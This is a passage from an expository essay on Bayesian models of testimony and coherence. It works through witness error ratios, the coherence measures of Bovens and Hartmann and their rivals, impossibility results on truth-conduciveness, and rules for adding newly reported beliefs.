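rounded up to a whole number. With a threshold of 80%, this gives:

| Prior probability | x = 1/2 | x = 1/5 | x = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
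| 0.000001 | 22 | 10 | 6 |

The required number of witnesses grows with the logarithm of the claim's improbability, so a claim that is a thousand times less likely needs only a few more. Raising the confidence threshold also adds few witnesses, for the same reason. For a prior of 0.01 and sources with x = 1/5, reaching 95% takes five reports and reaching 99% takes six.

People used such reasoning to argue about miracles long before this model existed. David Hume had claimed that no testimony could in practice outweigh our uniform experience of the laws of nature. The mathematician Babbage replied in *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles* of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1838) by imagining witnesses who are right 99 times in 100. The chance that six unconnected witnesses of this kind would all be wrong is one in a trillion. He put the chance of a dead man being restored to life,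 on Hume's principles, at one in 200 billion, which is five times the chance that all six witnesses are wrong.

That comparison alone doesn't determine how confident a hearer should be, and Babbage said it had to be combined with a further principle. If we take his witnesses to have p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, then by the formula for identical reports, a hearer should be less than 5% confident after five witnesses that the man came back to life, and 82% confident after six.

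Babbage concluded that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle if each was more likely to speak truly than falsely. The formula requires only that p be greater than q. Suppose each witness would report the resurrection with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.6 if it didn't. Most would report it either way, yet 68 such witnesses would be enough to reach 80%. Hardly anyone would be persuaded, probably because nobody would believe that 68 such people had reached their reports independently. The result depends more on the assumption of independence as the number of reports grows, since even a small chance of an error common to all the witnesses limits what their agreement can show.

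### The same calculation as a network

A Bayesian network produces the same numbers and makes the assumptions easier to change. Hartmann and Bovens draw one node for each fact, one for each report, and one for the conjunction of the facts. Arrows run from each fact to its own report and to the conjunction, and between facts that bear on each other. No arrow connects two reports or runs from a fact to another fact's report. These missing arrows express the independence of the sources because each node, given the nodes that point to it, is independent of every node that isn't downstream of it.

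Every node then needs a small table of probabilities. For the detective, the jacket has a probability of 0.40. The knife has a probability of 0.375 if there was a jacket and about 0.417 if there wasn't. Each report has a probability of 0.8 if its fact holds and 0.04 if it doesn't. The conjunction has a probability of 1 if both facts hold and 0 otherwise. Multiplying along the arrows gives the probability of any complete combination. For example, the probability of a jacket, a knife and both reports is 0.40 × 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.096, which matches the 960 cases in 10,000. To find joint confidence, the detective sets both report nodes to "reported" and has a computer update the other nodes, which gives the conjunction a probability of 0.85.

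For two witnesses this is more trouble than the formula, but it helps when the sources are not equally reliable. The detective can give each report node its own p and q. A weight vector is no longer enough, because it now matters which proposition is false as well as how many are. With error ratios x1 for the jacket witness and x2 for the knife witness, the bottom line of the formula becomes

P(both) + P(jacket only) × x2 + P(knife only) × x1 + P(neither) × x1x2

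Suppose the probability of a jacket without a knife is 0.40 and the probability of a knife without a jacket is 0.10. The weights are still 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. One witness has an error ratio of 1/20 and the other of 1/4. Joint confidence is 0.75 if the better witness reports the knife, but 0.58 if he reports the jacket. It is higher when he reports the knife because the knife is the less probable of the two claims, so a reliable report of it adds more support.

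Witnesses who differ in reliability are easier to handle when they all report the same fact, because their error ratios multiply and x1x2…xn replaces xⁿ. The order of their reports doesn't matter. One witness with an error ratio of 1/20 provides almost as much evidence as two with ratios of 1/5 each, whose combined ratio is 1/25.

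## How coherence is measured, and whether it favours truth

In the story of the jacket and the knife, most of the detective's doubt came from the chance that one witness was right and the other wrong. If both witnesses had reported the same fact, that doubt would not have arisen. Bovens and Hartmann use this difference to measure how well reports fit together.

### Confidence compared with its maximum

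Bovens and Hartmann start from an analogy. To judge a training program, we might divide a student's actual performance by what an ideal program would have produced. To judge the fit between reports, they divide the hearer's joint confidence by what it would have been if all the reported propositions had been equivalent, so that they had to be true or false together. In the search for a gene, this would mean that every test pointed to exactly the stretch where the actual results overlap. The prior joint probability a0 and the error ratio x stay the same in both calculations, which gives

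c = (a0 + (1 − a0)xⁿ) / (a0 + a1x + a2x² + … + anxⁿ)

For the jacket and the knife, with x = 1/20, the detective's joint confidence is 0.85 and the maximum is 0.99, so c is 0.86. For equivalent propositions c is always 1, and for any other set it is below 1.

Bovens and Hartmann explain why coherence can't be measured by dividing the hearer's joint confidence in the reports by the prior, though this might seem simpler. Reports of unrelated and improbable facts might double the hearer's confidence, while reports that agree completely on something already 90% probable can raise it by a factor of 10/9 at most. The unrelated reports would then count as more coherent.

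The value of c still depends on x, but whether a story fits together seems to have nothing to do with who tells it. Bovens and Hartmann therefore don't treat c as the degree of coherence. They call one set at least as coherent as another only if its c is at least as high for every x between 0 and 1. If each set has the higher c at some values of x, they say that neither is more coherent.

### A body in Tokyo

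Their example is a search for a murder victim's body in Tokyo. The police divide the map into 100 squares, each equally likely to contain the body, and two independent witnesses each name a range of squares. We can compare three pairs of reports:

| Pair | Squares reported | a0, a1, a2 | c at x = 0.2 | c at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41–60 and 51–70 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
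| Narrow | 50–60 and 51–61 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Broad | 26–60 and 41–75 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The narrow pair is more coherent than the base pair at every x. The reports in each pair overlap in ten squares, but the narrow reports hardly extend beyond them. The ranking of the base and broad pairs reverses at an x of about 0.30, so neither is more coherent than the other. Bovens and Hartmann think this matches intuition. The broad reports share a larger proportion of their squares, but they also cover much more of the city, and it is hard to say which matters more.

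A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. For two reports,

1/c = 1 + a1(x − x²) / (a0 + (1 − a0)x²)

At a given x, the pair with the lower value of a1 / (a0 + (1 − a0)x²) therefore has the higher c. This value is close to a1/a0 when the sources are nearly truth-tellers and close to a1 when they are nearly randomizers. One pair is at least as coherent as another if and only if its a1/a0 and its a1 are both no higher than the other pair's. The broad pair has the lower a1/a0 (1.5 against 2), but the base pair has the lower a1 (0.20 against 0.30), so the two pairs cannot be ranked.

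People can also disagree about coherence because they start with different probabilities. Two detectives may disagree about how often butlers use kitchen knives, and so about how well a story about a butler and a knife fits together. In the Tokyo example, everyone accepts that the squares are equally likely, yet the base and broad pairs still have no coherence ranking.

### Ravens and penguins

BonJour had asked for an account of coherence that explains why "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" clearly fit together, while "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" do not. To test their criterion, Bovens and Hartmann imagine an amateur birdwatcher who picks a bird from four equally common species, one of them ravens. She gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 1/4, and thinks that a quarter of the other birds are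 black. If not all ravens are black, she gives a raven only a 1/10 chance of being black. For the raven claims, c is then 0.72 at x = 0.2 and 0.69 at x = 0.5. For the unconnected claims, if they are independent and each has a probability of 1/4, c is 0.37 and 0.57. The raven claims have the higher c at every x, as BonJour wanted.

The example of a pet called Tweety compares a set of two reports with a set of three. One source says that Tweety is a bird, and another says that Tweety lives on the ground and can't fly. These reports fit together badly until a third source says that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that 1% of pets are penguins, 49% are birds that fly, 49% are ground-dwellers that aren't birds, and 1% are neither birds nor ground-dwellers. When x = 0.2, adding the third report raises c from 0.24 to 0.36, and it raises c at every other x too.

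Bovens and Hartmann argue that the way a source divides up a story should affect its coherence, even though "Tweety is a flightless bird" contains the same information as the two separate reports. If few men are unmarried and few unmarried people are men, there is tension between the reports that a culprit is a man and that the culprit is unmarried. The single report that he is a bachelor may be surprising, but it contains no such tension.

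Meijs (2005), in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, gives a more troublesome variation on Tweety, replacing the report about the penguin with one that Tweety's natural habitat is Antarctica. He supposes that if Tweety is a flightless bird, it comes from there, but also allows a one in ten billion chance that Tweety is a blue whale. The new report again raises joint confidence whatever the value of x. But the possible whale makes c fall very slightly when x is above about 0.99999999, so Bovens and Hartmann can't call the larger set more coherent. Their criterion requires that c not fall even when the sources are barely distinguishable from randomizers, and few people would let such sources decide which set is more coherent.

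Meijs has a more general objection. Suppose that two witnesses make the same report and a third then repeats it. Confidence rises, although the report is no more surprising than before, the witnesses are no more reliable, and c was already 1. So something besides surprise, reliability and coherence must affect confidence. The obvious candidate is the number of reports, but Meijs finds it ad hoc to add this as a fourth factor. Bovens and Hartmann had treated a set's size as part of its identity, so that it need not count as a separate factor. This is reasonable for comparing sets of the same size, but it fits poorly with the Tweety example, which compares two reports with three.

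In *Coherence and the Role of Specificity*, Bovens and Hartmann (2005) responded to similar cases from Meijs and Igor Douven by conceding that their own criterion sometimes gives no ranking where we have an intuitive one. They pointed out that economists accept a similar limitation when they compare inequality between countries using Lorenz dominance, a standard criterion that ranks only some distributions of income.

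### Measures that ignore reliability

Other philosophers have proposed measures that give every set a single number, based only on the probabilities of the propositions in it. Tomoji Shogenji's measure (1999) compares the probability that all the propositions are true with what it would be if they were independent:

P(R1 and … and Rn) / [P(R1) × … × P(Rn)]

Erik Olsson and David Glass separately proposed measuring overlap in 2002. They divide the probability that all the propositions are true by the probability that at least one is:

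P(R1 and … and Rn) / P(R1 or … or Rn)

In *Coherence of Information*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) combine the two ideas by dividing the Olsson–Glass overlap by the overlap the propositions would have if they were independent but kept their individual probabilities.

In the base pair from Tokyo, each report has a probability of 0.20, and both are true with probability 0.10. If they were independent, both would be true with probability 0.04, so Shogenji's measure gives 0.10/0.04, or 2.5. At least one is true with probability 0.30, so the Olsson–Glass measure gives 1/3. With independence it would have given 0.04/0.36, or 1/9, so Hartmann and Trpin's measure gives 3. For the three pairs the results are:

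| Pair | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass | Hartmann–Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Narrow | 8.3 | 0.83 | 14.3 |
| Broad | 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.9 |

All three measures rank the narrow pair highest. They differ in how they rank the base and broad pairs, which Bovens and Hartmann leave unranked. For two reports, the Olsson–Glass measure equals a0/(a0 + a1), so its ranking always matches the one c gives for sources that are almost truth-tellers.

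The measures also disagree about complete agreement. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. In one case two witnesses both say Steve did it, and in another two witnesses both say it was Steve, Martin or David. The Olsson–Glass measure gives 1 in both cases, while Shogenji's gives 10 for Steve alone and 3.3 for the three men. Olsson thinks both results are intuitive, because the witnesses agree completely in both cases, but agreement on a single name is more striking.

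Adding a proposition to a set can never raise its score on the Olsson–Glass measure, because the larger set is no more likely to be entirely true and no less likely to contain at least one truth. Hartmann and Trpin object that "John loves steak" and "John is a vegetarian" fit together better once we add that John gave up meat a week ago for his health. In the Tweety example, the Olsson–Glass measure stays at 0.01 when we add that Tweety is a penguin, while Shogenji's rises from 0.04 to 4 and Hartmann and Trpin's from 0.03 to 3.

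Philosophers have tried to settle such disputes with general principles. Dependence requires a measure to score sets of positively correlated propositions above a neutral value and sets of negatively correlated ones below it. Agreement requires coherence to rise whenever every part of a story becomes more probable given any other part. Michael Schippers proved in 2014 that no measure can satisfy both principles, though each sounds reasonable.

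Hartmann and Trpin give an example where the principles conflict. At one company, the marketing manager has a 90% chance of being involved in a decision. The designer goes ahead with her ideas 90% of the time without him but only 60% of the time with him. At a second company, the manager has a 10% chance of being involved, and the designer goes ahead 10% of the time without him and 55% with him. Suppose witnesses at each company report that the manager was involved and that the designer went ahead. Each report is more probable given the other at the first company, where the manager discourages the designer, than at the second, where he encourages her. Agreement therefore implies that the first company's reports are more coherent, although the second company's seem to fit together better. Hartmann and Trpin reject Agreement for this reason, and they reject Dependence as a rule for large sets.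 When they generated 10,000 random probability distributions, Dependence applied to 2,400 of them for sets of three propositions, but to none for sets of six.

Another family of measures averages how strongly the parts of a set support one another. Branden Fitelson proposed one in 2003, and Douven and Meijs built several in *Measuring coherence* (2007) and defended one of them. These measures require many more calculations as sets grow. For seven reports, a related measure that averages overlaps needs 966 calculations, while Hartmann and Trpin's measure needs two.

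Experiments might show which measure comes closest to ordinary judgment. Bovens and Hartmann predicted in 2003, without testing it, that most people would agree with their criterion where it ranks two sets and would disagree with one another where it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2017 study by Jakob Koscholke and Marc Jekel found that Douven and Meijs's measure and one by William Roche matched people's judgments better than the other established measures. The encyclopedia also cites an experiment by Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn, *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies* (2009), to support the view that people rely on coherence when deciding what to believe. Hartmann and Trpin accept that people reason this way but deny that this shows they ought to.

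### Does more coherence mean more confidence?

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that more coherent stories can be less likely to be true. A detective can often make a puzzling set of beliefs more coherent by adding an explanation, but a longer story can't be more probable than the shorter one it contains. This is true of the propositions alone, but Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that it need not be true once we take into account that sources have reported them. With the figures used for Tweety and x = 0.2, a hearer should be 5% confident after two reports that Tweety is a flightless bird. After the third report, about the penguin, she should be 20% confident that all three are true.

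A fair test of coherence must compare sets of reports that are equally surprising and come from equally reliable sources. Philosophers call a measure "truth-conducive" if, under these conditions, greater coherence always brings greater confidence that all the reports are true. In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure based only on the probabilities of the propositions can be truth-conducive.

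Two investigations, a burglary and a fraud, illustrate the proof. Detectives have three reports on each crime. The weights are (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) for the burglary and (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5) for the fraud. Both stories have a prior joint probability of 0.1, so they are equally surprising.

| Error ratio (x) | Joint confidence, burglary | Joint confidence, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
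| 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The burglary reports deserve more confidence than the fraud reports when x is below 1/3, and less when x is above it. With good sources, the main worry is that exactly one report is false, which is less likely in the burglary case. With poor sources, the detectives also have to worry that two reports are false, which is much more likely in the burglary case.

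A measure that ignores reliability has to rank the two stories once and for all. If it puts the burglary first, it is wrong for sources with x = 0.5, and if it puts the fraud first, it is wrong for sources with x = 0.2. A tie doesn't help on Bovens and Hartmann's definition, which says that a set at least as coherent as another must deserve at least as much confidence. If each proposition within a story is equally likely to be false, then the measures of Shogenji, of Olsson and Glass, and of Hartmann and Trpin all put the fraud first. All three therefore mislead detectives whose sources are fairly good. (Bovens and Hartmann's own example works in the same way, with a reversal at x = 0.2.)

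The reversal requires at least three reports. With two equally surprising pairs, the pair with the lower a1 always deserves more confidence. With three reports, a story deserves more confidence at every x only if neither its a1 nor its 2a1 + a2 is higher than the other story's, and at least one is lower. The burglary has the lower a1, but its 2a1 + a2 is 0.8, against 0.6 for the fraud, so neither story meets this condition.

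The result shows that greater coherence does not guarantee greater probability, but coherence could still be a useful guide. In the two investigations, the wrong ranking is off by only one to three percentage points of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which more coherent sets were usually more probable, for almost every established measure of coherence.

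Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we should stop expecting coherence to rank every pair of sets. If one set has a higher c than another at every x, and the two are equally surprising and the same size, it also deserves more confidence at every x. They compare this to the claim that well-read people tend to be more cultured, which we can believe even if we can't always say which of two people has read more. But we learn little from their guarantee, because they defined coherence by its effect on confidence and left out the pairs for which that effect varies.

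Olsson proved a different impossibility result in 2005. He considered two witnesses who make the same report and whose reliability the hearer doesn't know. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, describes a model of this kind that Olsson used. Both witnesses are truth-tellers with probability r, and otherwise both are randomizers. Suppose they name Forbes as the culprit, and his prior probability of guilt is h. A randomizer names him with probability h too, whether or not he is guilty. After both have named him, the probability that he is guilty is

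(r + (1 − r)h²) / (r + (1 − r)h)

If r is 0.1, Forbes is guilty with probability 0.57 when h is 0.1 and 0.49 when h is 0.3. If r is 0.01, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.32, so the order reverses. Shogenji's measure gives 10 for agreement on the less likely suspect (h = 0.1) and 3.3 for agreement on the likelier one (h = 0.3), so its ranking is wrong when r is 0.01. The Olsson–Glass measure gives 1 in both cases, so it doesn't rank them. Olsson's theorem is that any measure which distinguishes between such cases will be wrong for some value of r.

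Olsson holds the probability of reliability fixed but lets the surprise vary. A critic could therefore say that his two cases differ in more than coherence. Bovens and Hartmann hold both fixed, so their result avoids this criticism.

### What should stay equal

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that defenders of coherence have several ways to escape both results. Meijs had earlier listed three responses to Bovens and Hartmann's proof: let coherence depend on reliability, find a fourth influence on confidence, or accept that some sets can't be ranked against each other. The first would work, because c at the actual value of x always correctly ranks sets that are equally surprising and the same size. But the same story could then become more coherent than a rival just because different people told it. Neither Meijs nor Bovens and Hartmann could think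 of a plausible fourth influence for sets of the same size, which leaves the third response, a partial ranking.

In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Two people who independently assert the same thing support it in a way that one person asserting it twice does not, although the content is the same. This is true, but the assumption of conditional independence already rules out the case of one person repeating himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if coherence isn't a matter of content, it is also unclear what the coherence theory is about.

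Huemer's other, more promising suggestion is that a fair comparison should hold fixed the prior probability of each individual report, as well as that of the whole story. The burglary and the fraud fail this test, because their individual reports have average priors of 0.37 and 0.30 respectively. For three reports, Huemer's condition removes the problem completely. Fixing these priors also fixes 2a1 + a2, so the story with the lower a1 deserves more confidence at every x. Schupbach (2008), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, also disputes what Bovens and Hartmann hold equal.

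The problem returns with four reports. Suppose two stories have weights (0.05, 0, 0.55, 0, 0.40) and (0.05, 0.08, 0.07, 0.72, 0.08), and every report within a story is equally likely to be false. Both stories have a prior joint probability of 0.05, and each report has a prior of 0.325. At x = 0.1, we should be 90% confident in the first story, where exactly one error is impossible, and 84% confident in the second. At x = 0.5 the order reverses, with 23.5% for the first and 24.7% for the second. Huemer could require more probabilities to be equal, such as the probability that each pair of reports is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that such conditions may make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

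### Can worthless reports support one another?

All these results concern reports that each provide some evidence on their own. BonJour had claimed that agreement could make a story credible even if no single report provided any evidence for it, but Huemer proved in 1997 that this is impossible if the reports are conditionally independent. By 2011 Huemer no longer thought that his proof refuted coherentism, because he thought coherentists could accept a weaker kind of independence. They only need a second witness to be more likely to agree with the first if the first report is true than if it is false.

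Suppose that Forbes is 50% likely to be guilty. If he is guilty, there is a 50% chance that both witnesses name him and a 50% chance that neither does. If he is innocent, there is a 10% chance that both name him, a 10% chance that neither does, and an 80% chance that exactly one does, with each witness equally likely to be that one. Each witness names Forbes half the time whether or not he is guilty, so one report alone doesn't change the probability that he is guilty. But if both name him, that probability rises to 83%.

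As Huemer realized, this has the unwelcome consequence that the probability of Forbes's guilt also rises to 83% if neither witness names him. Whenever two reports are worthless separately but raise confidence together, the absence of both also raises it. Huemer therefore proposes instead to define a worthless report as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it.

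This removes the problem with silence, but it means accepting much of what Lewis wanted. If a report is worthless in this new sense and agreement raises confidence, then a hearer who has only one report should already be more confident than before, because the other witness might agree. So the report has some credibility of its own. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he no longer thinks that probability theory refutes it.

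Poston accepts Huemer's original theorem but denies that individual reports must change a hearer's mind for their coherence to do so. As an example, he describes seeing an odd shadow in his young son's room one night and ignoring it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". His children often pretended to see animals, so he took none of these events as evidence at the time. But together they led him to search the room, where he found a snake.

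On Poston's account, noticing that the reports fitted together made him see that each was evidence. Poston compares this to tossing a coin that everyone assumes is fair. After 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, a reasonable person gives up that assumption, although she hadn't treated any single toss as evidence against it. Ordinary conditionalization can't represent this change, because under it someone who is certain that a coin is fair, or that a source is a randomizer, stays certain whatever happens. Poston therefore uses a rule from Christopher Meacham that lets people return to their underlying standards of evidence and correct what they had assumed.

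The snake example can be explained without assuming that people revise their assumptions in this way, though they sometimes do. If the initial chance of a snake in the room was one in 10,000, and the three events were independent with an error ratio of 1/10 each, the probability of a snake would have been 0.1% after the shadow, 1% after the boy's remark and 9% after the girl's. A parent could easily fail to notice the first two changes, but 9% is high enough to justify moving the furniture to look for it.

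## When a new report can be added to what is already believed

Reports usually arrive one at a time, so the hearer already believes something when the next one comes. Suppose the detective believes the reports about the jacket and the knife when a third witness turns up. She can calculate her joint confidence in three propositions with the formula she used for two. But she also needs a standard to compare the result with, and Bovens and Hartmann's papers give two different ones.

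### Two rules

In their 2000 paper, Bovens and Hartmann compare the new joint confidence with the old. The hearer may add a new proposition if and only if

P(R1 and … and Rn+1 | all n + 1 reports) ≥ P(R1 and … and Rn | the first n reports)

We can call this the no-loss rule, because it lets her believe more only if she becomes no less confident in the whole. In the paper with the Greenland lecture, Hartmann and Bovens compare the new joint confidence with the threshold for belief:

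P(R1 and … and Rn+1 | all n + 1 reports) ≥ t

This is the fixed-threshold rule. (The 2000 paper also has a version of the no-loss rule for hearers who don't know how reliable their sources are, which averages over the possible error ratios.)

The two rules give the same result when the old joint confidence is exactly t, as Bovens and Hartmann stipulate in their 2000 paper. The stipulation is harmless for a single report. But a report that passes the test usually raises joint confidence above t, so the stipulation is false when the next report arrives. The no-loss rule then sets a higher threshold than before, while the fixed-threshold rule lets the hearer accept a report that lowers joint confidence, as long as it stays at or above t. Bovens and Hartmann drop the stipulation later in the same paper, when they turn to Bayesian networks, so the fixed-threshold rule is probably closer to what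 they intended.

### A third witness who fits and one who doesn't

Hartmann and Bovens illustrate their rule with the two overlapping circles that stood for the jacket and the knife. The weights are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35, the error ratio x is 1/20, and joint confidence after two reports is 0.85. They set the threshold at 0.80 and add a third report in two ways.

In one version, the new proposition is "extremely plausible" given the old ones. The weights become (0.15, 0, 0.50, 0.35), and joint confidence rises to

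0.15 / (0.15 + 0 + 0.50 × 0.0025 + 0.35 × 0.000125) = 0.99

Both rules let the detective add the proposition. (The paper's diagram gives the last weight as 0.20, but the weights must sum to 1, and the calculation correctly uses 0.35.) The example is more extreme than the description suggests, because a1 is zero, so exactly one of the three propositions can never be false on its own, and in the diagram the new proposition is true exactly when both old ones are. The third witness is in effect repeating the whole story, so the detective becomes much more confident without learning anything new.

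In the other version, the new proposition is "rather implausible" given the old ones. We can imagine that the third witness calls the murderer a stranger to the house. All three propositions are true with probability 0.05, each pair is true without the third with probability 0.10, each is true alone with probability 0.15, and none is true with probability 0.20. The weights are therefore (0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.20), and joint confidence falls to

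0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.0025 + 0.20 × 0.000125) = 0.76

Under both rules, the detective should now leave the proposition out. Hartmann and Bovens point out that more reliable sources would change the verdict. Joint confidence reaches 0.80 once x falls to about 0.039, so three witnesses with error ratios of 1/26 would be good enough. But the no-loss rule would still exclude the proposition, because better witnesses would also have made her more confident in the first two reports. At every x above zero, she would have been more confident in those two than in all three.

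### What the new report has to achieve

The weights hide what the hearer most wants to know, which is how the new proposition bears on what she already believes. We can bring this out with three numbers:

- b is her joint confidence in the old propositions before the new report.
- f is the probability of the new proposition if all the old ones are true.
- d is the probability of the new proposition given only that the old sources made their reports, which may be wrong.

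Before the new report, her confidence that everything is true, old and new, is bf. The new source makes its report with probability p if the new proposition is true and q if it is false, so the chance of getting the report is dp + (1 − d)q. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence after the report is bf × p / (dp + (1 − d)q). Dividing top and bottom by p gives

new joint confidence = bf / (d + x(1 − d))

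The no-loss rule requires this to be at least b, which means that

f ≥ d + x(1 − d)

For the stranger, b is 0.853, f is 0.333 and d is 0.343. The formula gives 0.76 again, but the no-loss rule fails because it requires f to be at least 0.376.

The formula is more general than the weights in one respect. It contains only the new source's error ratio, so the old sources may differ in reliability by any amount, and their quality affects the result only through b and d. If the detective keeps the first two witnesses, a better third witness would need an error ratio of about 1/54 to bring joint confidence up to 0.80. Even a truth-teller would bring it only to 0.83, so under the no-loss rule the detective could not add something she knew to be true.

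Bovens and Hartmann (2005), in *Belief Expansion, Contextual Fit and the Reliability of Information Sources*, use the term "contextual fit" for how well new information suits what someone believes. The gap between f and d is one way to put a number on it. Here are five possible third reports, all from witnesses with an error ratio of 1/20, with some invented probabilities:

| Third report | f | d | Confidence in the old two afterwards | Confidence in all three |
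|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was both a jacket and a knife | 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The murderer came in by the kitchen door | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| The murderer knew where the silver was | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| It rained that night in another city | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| The murderer was a stranger to the house | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

(For the kitchen door and the silver, the probability is 0.30 if the story of the jacket and the knife is wrong in any way.)

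With a threshold of 0.80, the fixed-threshold rule admits every report except the last, while the no-loss rule admits only the repeated story and the kitchen door. The no-loss rule is so strict that it excludes the report about the silver, even though that report raises the detective's confidence in the jacket and the knife from 0.85 to 0.89 and she should be 94% confident that it is true. The rule excludes it because her confidence in all three together is 0.84, below the original 0.85.

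The rain report illustrates a general problem. If the new proposition has nothing to do with the old ones, then f equals d, and the no-loss rule requires d ≥ d + x(1 − d). That is impossible unless the source is a truth-teller or the proposition was already certain. A person who followed the rule could therefore never learn an unrelated fact from a fallible source, however good, and nobody forms beliefs this way. The weather report and the murder story could go into separate information sets, but then the division into sets, rather than the rule, would make it possible to accept the weather report.

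The detective couldn't have reached her present beliefs by the no-loss rule either. After the first witness, she was 93% confident of the jacket. Adding the second witness's report about the knife lowered her confidence in both claims together to 85%, so under the rule she should have refused it. If she had heard the witnesses in the other order and followed the rule, she would have accepted the report about the knife and refused the one about the jacket.

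The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as the hearer grows more confident of her old beliefs. In the kitchen-door example, f must be at least 0.48 when she is 85% confident of the old story, and at least 0.89 when she is 99% confident. The threshold rises because new evidence can raise joint confidence only by removing some of the doubt about the old beliefs. When little doubt is left, even a small risk that the new proposition is false outweighs the doubt removed. Under this rule, someone with well-supported beliefs could add almost nothing except what those beliefs already implied.

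The fixed-threshold rule avoids this by letting the hearer add unrelated reports as long as her confidence doesn't fall below the threshold. The detective can accept the report about the rain, which lowers her confidence from 0.85 to 0.81, but not another like it, which would lower it to 0.77.

### Believing more and risking less

Klein and Warfield's argument against coherence seems to show that adding a belief cannot raise joint confidence. In their example, a detective believes that Mr Dunnit committed a murder. He had a motive, and several credible witnesses claim to have seen him do it, but another credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but there are more of them, and the new one might be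 false.

Bovens and Olsson (2002) reply in *Believing More, Risking Less* that the reports must be counted too, as Schippers (2015) explains in *The Problem of Coherence and Truth Redux*. The longer set has one more report supporting it.

The compact formula shows how both sides can be right about the mathematics. If the detective adds the twin without any report, she multiplies her confidence by f, which can only lower it or leave it as it was, as Klein and Warfield point out. A report allows her to divide the result by d + x(1 − d), which is less than 1, and if the twin fits well enough with the rest, her confidence ends up higher than it was before. The witness to the kitchen door has this effect in the other murder. After his report, the first detective believes one thing more, but her risk of being wrong somewhere in her story falls from 15% to 11%.

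But this compares her risk at two different times. Once the detective has heard the report about the kitchen door, she could decline to believe it and keep only her beliefs about the jacket and the knife. Her risk would then be 9%, because the report supports those two beliefs whether or not she accepts it. At any one moment, the larger set is at least as risky as the smaller one, just as Klein and Warfield said. Bovens and Olsson's reply shows that someone who gathers more testimony can end up with more beliefs and less risk than she started with, but not that accepting the latest proposition reduced her risk.

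This is a problem for the no-loss rule in particular. The rule compares the hearer's confidence in the larger set now with her confidence in the smaller set before the report, and she can't unhear the report. If both sets are assessed on all the reports, the smaller set is always at least as probable as the larger one. The fixed-threshold rule requires only that the larger set be probable enough, so it doesn't depend on her earlier confidence.

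### When each belief passes but the set fails

After the witness has said that the murderer was a stranger, the detective should be 91% confident of that proposition but 76% confident that all three propositions are true. With a threshold of 80%, the new proposition passes when tested individually, but the enlarged set fails the joint test that Bovens and Hartmann use.

This result is uncomfortable because the evidence supports all three claims equally. After the three reports, the jacket, the knife and the stranger each have a probability of 0.91, and any two of them have a joint probability of 0.83. The detective leaves out the stranger only because she heard about him last. If the witness to the knife had come third, she would have believed in the jacket and the stranger and left out the knife, even though she would have had the same reports. The order of the reports affects what she believes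 under the fixed-threshold rule, but it doesn't affect the probabilities she reaches by conditionalization.

Bovens and Hartmann come close to this problem at the end of their 2000 paper. They note that even when the enlarged set fails, the model still gives a probability for every combination of propositions. They describe the general task as finding a function that turns these probabilities into a set of propositions that someone can reasonably believe, but they leave that function for later work. Without it, their rule can only determine whether a person who insists on keeping all her old beliefs can reasonably add one more.

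A defender of the proposition-by-proposition reading could appeal to Merricks's *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995), which replied to Klein and Warfield that nothing the detective believed about Dunnit becomes less likely when she adds the twin. On his view, likelihood of truth belongs to particular beliefs and not to whole systems, so it doesn't matter that the system as a whole is less likely to be true. The scoring approach to belief also supports this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* takes the value of a set of beliefs to be the sum of the values of its members. With a threshold of 0.80, a false belief loses four times what a true one gains, so believing that the murderer was a stranger has an expected value of 0.91 − 4 × 0.09, or about 0.56, and the detective does worse by leaving it out. But if she scored the three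 propositions as a single belief that is true only if all of them are, its expected value would be 0.76 − 4 × 0.24, or about −0.22.

Bovens and Hartmann could reply that people want to reason from their beliefs together. If the detective is going to arrest someone because he is a stranger who owns a butler's jacket and a kitchen knife, she needs all three propositions to be true, so her joint confidence of 0.76 is what matters. This is a good reason to calculate joint confidence before the arrest, but a less convincing reason for her to have no opinion on whether the murderer was a stranger. If the question is only whether to believe the third witness, the proposition-by-proposition reading seems better, although it lets her believe each proposition without believing their conjunction, as in the preface paradox.

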